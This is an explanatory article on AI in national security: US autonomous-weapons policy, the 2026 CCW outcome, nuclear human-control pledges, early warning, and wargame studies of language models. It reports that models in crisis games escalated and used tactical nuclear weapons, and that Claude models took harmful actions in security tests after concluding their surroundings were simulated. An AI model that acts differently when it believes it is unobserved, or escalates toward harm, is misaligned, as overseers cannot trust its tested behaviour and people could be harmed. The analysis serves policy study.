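On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security. It gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline fell on 3 September, so the January 2023 provisions may since have changed.

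Some in Congress worried about the direction of the change. The memorandum required the armed forces to adopt AI faster and reversed several Biden-era oversight requirements, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a rapid revision and asked how the Pentagon would protect troops and allies if the new text sped up fielding, shortened testing or left commanders less room for judgement.

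The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* says that Hegseth's order in January to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts had already implied that the Pentagon would reassess its earlier restraints. The Senate panel's rules would need the approval of both houses of Congress and the president to become law.

A yearly review makes sense because the technology changes fast and the 2012 definitions predate language models. It also gives each administration a regular opportunity to loosen the rules without asking Congress. A 2023 law requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, so they can object to a change but can't block it.

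### Software that only recommends

Suppose a program searches images of a town and gives an officer a list of 60 buildings, each with a priority and a recommended weapon. The officer approves 58 of them in an hour, and missiles fly to their coordinates.

The missiles are not autonomous weapons under the 2023 directive because the officer selected the targets. The program may not be a weapon system. If it is part of one, it performs functions that the directive expressly allows in a semi-autonomous weapon, such as identifying possible targets and alerting an operator to them. Neither the missiles nor the program needs the senior review.

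If an engineer removes the approval step and connects the list directly to the missiles, the combined system selects and engages targets by itself, so it needs both reviews. The program is no more likely than before to mistake a school for a barracks, but three senior officials must now examine how often it does.

The gap would matter little if the officer reliably caught the mistakes. The directive says an operator must keep control over the decision to select a target, but it sets no minimum time for that decision and requires no independent source of evidence. It would therefore be hard to show that an officer who spends a minute on each building has lost control under the directive.

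Maven, which ranks targets for people to approve, shows that the example is realistic. According to the Brennan Center, its algorithms in 2024 reportedly identified a tank correctly about 60% of the time in good weather and 30% in snow. Newer versions may well do better. The Brennan Center also cites press investigations reporting that Israeli forces did not sufficiently corroborate AI-recommended targets in Gaza, partly because analysts were under great pressure to approve them quickly.

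CSIS proposes to treat the whole chain of software that leads to a strike as a weapon system. That would close the gap, but three senior officials could not review every update to the maps, databases and messaging programs the chain includes. A narrower rule might cover only software that names a target or recommends a weapon.

Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* reports that some weapons can now run fully autonomously but the military fields them as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone". The directive permits this because it defines a semi-autonomous weapon by how the military intends to use it. Commanders may not switch such a weapon to autonomous use without specific approval. If only that rule prevents the switch, the weapon has the same weakness as a laboratory agent whose limits exist only in its prompt.

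### The decision in Geneva

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. On 21 November 2026, they told a group of government experts to draw up an international instrument on autonomous weapons during 2027 and 2028, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The states will decide whether the instrument is a binding protocol or a voluntary framework only after it is drafted.

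The United States preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions. One reason is the view of some senior defence leaders, recorded in a Congressional Research Service primer (2026), that the country may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already governs these weapons, and raised procedural objections. Israel also opposed binding rules, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN 'killer robots' talks end without binding agreement, militaries resist*.

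Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a treaty. Most governments at the conference agreed with them that the laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a treaty in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, although JURIST describes the 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

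The seven states had proposed 25 days of negotiation and a draft treaty in 2027. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, then suggested a slower timetable of 15 days in each of the two years. In the same week, 163 countries voted at the UN for a resolution supporting international controls. A majority can pass a resolution there despite objections, which is impossible under the CCW.

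*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes in detail how the treaty mandate disappeared. At about two in the morning on the last night, the draft still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", though it no longer included a promise of a treaty. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed. Løvold openly favours a treaty and relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors, but his account of the outcome agrees with JURIST's.

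Under the changed wording, the instrument need not prohibit anything. The experts must also draft it by consensus, so Russia or the United States can block a strict text in 2028 as easily as in 2026. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted it and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control". Still, the experts now have an instrument to draft, which is more than the earlier discussions had produced.

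States that want a treaty sooner could negotiate one outside the consensus talks, as governments did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 after such talks had stalled. Neither Russia nor the United States joined either treaty. An autonomous weapons treaty made this way would probably also lack the countries that matter most, but it could still make the weapons harder to sell and to justify publicly.

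A treaty could also have the same gap as the US directive, because UN guidance defines autonomous weapons in much the same way. That definition excludes a program that gives an officer a list. A requirement for meaningful human control would cover more, because a court or an inspector could ask what the officer had time to check.

### The promises about nuclear launch

The strictest limit governments have stated applies to nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It was the first time the two countries had said this jointly. The one-sentence statement is a political commitment that doesn't define control or include a procedure for checking compliance.

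A month later, Congress included a related policy in section 1638 of the annual defence law, the National Defense Authorization Act for 2025. Under this policy, the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The section sets no penalty for violating it. A 2023 bill would have gone further by denying federal money for any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but it did not become law.

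Britain, France and the United States had gone further in 2022, in a paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised to keep human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to the evidence a leader receives, which the US–China statement does not cover.

Russia had made no matching pledge when Biden and Xi issued theirs. It inherited a Soviet system called Perimeter, which could pass on a launch order if a nuclear attack killed the leadership. By most accounts, officers in a bunker still had to take the final step to launch. North Korea's 2022 law on nuclear forces provides for a strike "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers the command system. This may mean that officers would follow orders given in advance, rather than that a computer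 would fire the missiles, but the law doesn't specify.

Both cases show why a state might want more automation even though no leader wants to give a machine control of a launch. A government that fears losing its leaders in the first minutes of a war has a reason to prepare a response that does not depend on them.

### Warning and advice

A person can make the final decision and still rely on a machine for nearly everything that leads up to it. On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites detected what appeared to be five missiles on their way from the United States. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. Sunlight on clouds had set off the alarm.

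If Petrov had passed the alarm on as genuine and the leadership had ordered a launch, people would have made every decision, so the promise in the US–China statement would have been kept without preventing the launch.

AI could help in such a case, for example by comparing the satellite signal with radar faster than a person can. It could also make a warning harder to doubt. Petrov knew the satellite system was new, which gave him a simple reason to distrust it. An officer reading a language model's fluent summary of data from hundreds of sensors may have no such reason. False alarms will also far outnumber real ones, as with rare faults in a plant's pump, because a large-scale nuclear attack has never happened.

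A missile launched from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States, and detecting and confirming it uses up much of that time. A president might have ten minutes or less to decide how to respond, which leaves little chance to examine how a model reached its assessment.

The US military intends to use AI at this stage. In 2024, General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said that AI would inform leaders faster, while people would continue to make the decisions. This plan is consistent with all the promises, including the one from 2022, if "involvement" means only that a person reads the model's output. A stricter promise would require at least one warning channel that uses no AI, so that officers could compare it with the AI's output.

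### Crisis games played by language models

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested how five language models, including GPT-4, Claude 2.0 and Llama 2, behave when they command a state. Each game had eight invented nations, all run by copies of the same model. Over 14 turns, each nation chose from 27 actions that ranged from opening peace talks to a nuclear strike, and another model described the consequences. Games began with a calm world, an invasion or a cyberattack.

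All five models escalated at some point, often in sudden, hard-to-predict ways. They tended to build up arms even when the game began calmly. Nuclear strikes were rare, and the most severe behaviour came from a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, which no developer would sell as an adviser.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London used newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games against each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

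At least one side used a tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapon in 20 of the 21 games. No model surrendered or gave in to its opponent's demands, however badly it was losing. All-out nuclear war was rare. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline but escalated sharply when a known deadline was close.

One objection is that these games do not predict how a staffed command would behave. A real president has advisers who can disagree, and officers must authenticate an order before they carry it out. The games left out these people and put the model in charge, which no government has proposed. They also supplied the crisis and the list of options. A model trained on a great deal of fiction and strategic theory may simply be continuing the kind of story in which such weapons are used.

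The models may also have recognised that nobody would die in the crisis games. In Anthropic's security tests, Claude models took harmful actions after concluding that their surroundings were simulated. If the same happened here, the 95% figure overestimates what these models would do with real weapons, but nobody can run that test with real weapons to find out.

A comparison with human players answers part of this objection. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared 214 national security experts, who played a fictional US–China crisis in teams, with language models that simulated teams in the same crisis. The experts and models took broadly similar approaches but differed considerably on particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive, depending on the scenario and the instructions. Both groups were playing a game, so the artificial setting alone cannot explain the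 difference.

These studies are therefore poor forecasts of war but useful tests of a model as an adviser. Staff will come to trust an adviser that usually agrees with them, and may then follow it when it disagrees for a bad reason. The effect of the deadline is especially relevant because a real nuclear decision always has one. In a real crisis the staff would probably see only one answer, so before using a model for advice, a command could give it the same situation a hundred times, with different wording and time limits, and see how often the recommendation changes.

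### Who checks and who can waive

| Rule | Who checks compliance | Who can waive or change it |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | The Pentagon, with some reporting to Congress | The deputy secretary can waive the senior review, and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive |
| The planned UN instrument | Not yet decided | Any member state can block a text |
| US–China statement | No outside body | Either government |
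| US law on AI and nuclear safeguards | Congress, through its oversight of the Pentagon | Congress, by passing another law |

The directive has the most detailed checks, but the department that wants the weapons also carries out the checks. DefenseScoop reports that the Pentagon has said little about which weapons have gone through the review. The Pentagon has also halved the staff of the office that oversees much of the testing, according to the Brennan Center. A law from December 2024 requires annual reports to Congress, until 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Lawmakers can use these reports to ask about particular systems, although they would learn little from them about software that only recommends targets.

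An international rule would be harder to check. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone that waits for a person's approval looks the same as one that doesn't, and a software update can remove the need for approval after the inspectors leave. Inspectors could ask for records of who approved each strike, but a state at war is unlikely to hand them over. States keep nuclear command systems even more secret, because an enemy who understood one would know how to disable it.

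Some protections on nuclear weapons don't depend on anyone keeping a promise. Many US weapons have coded locks, and launching a land-based missile requires several officers to turn keys at the same time. A language model without the codes or keys cannot launch these weapons. But these safeguards would not prevent a launch if a false warning convinced the people who hold the codes and keys.
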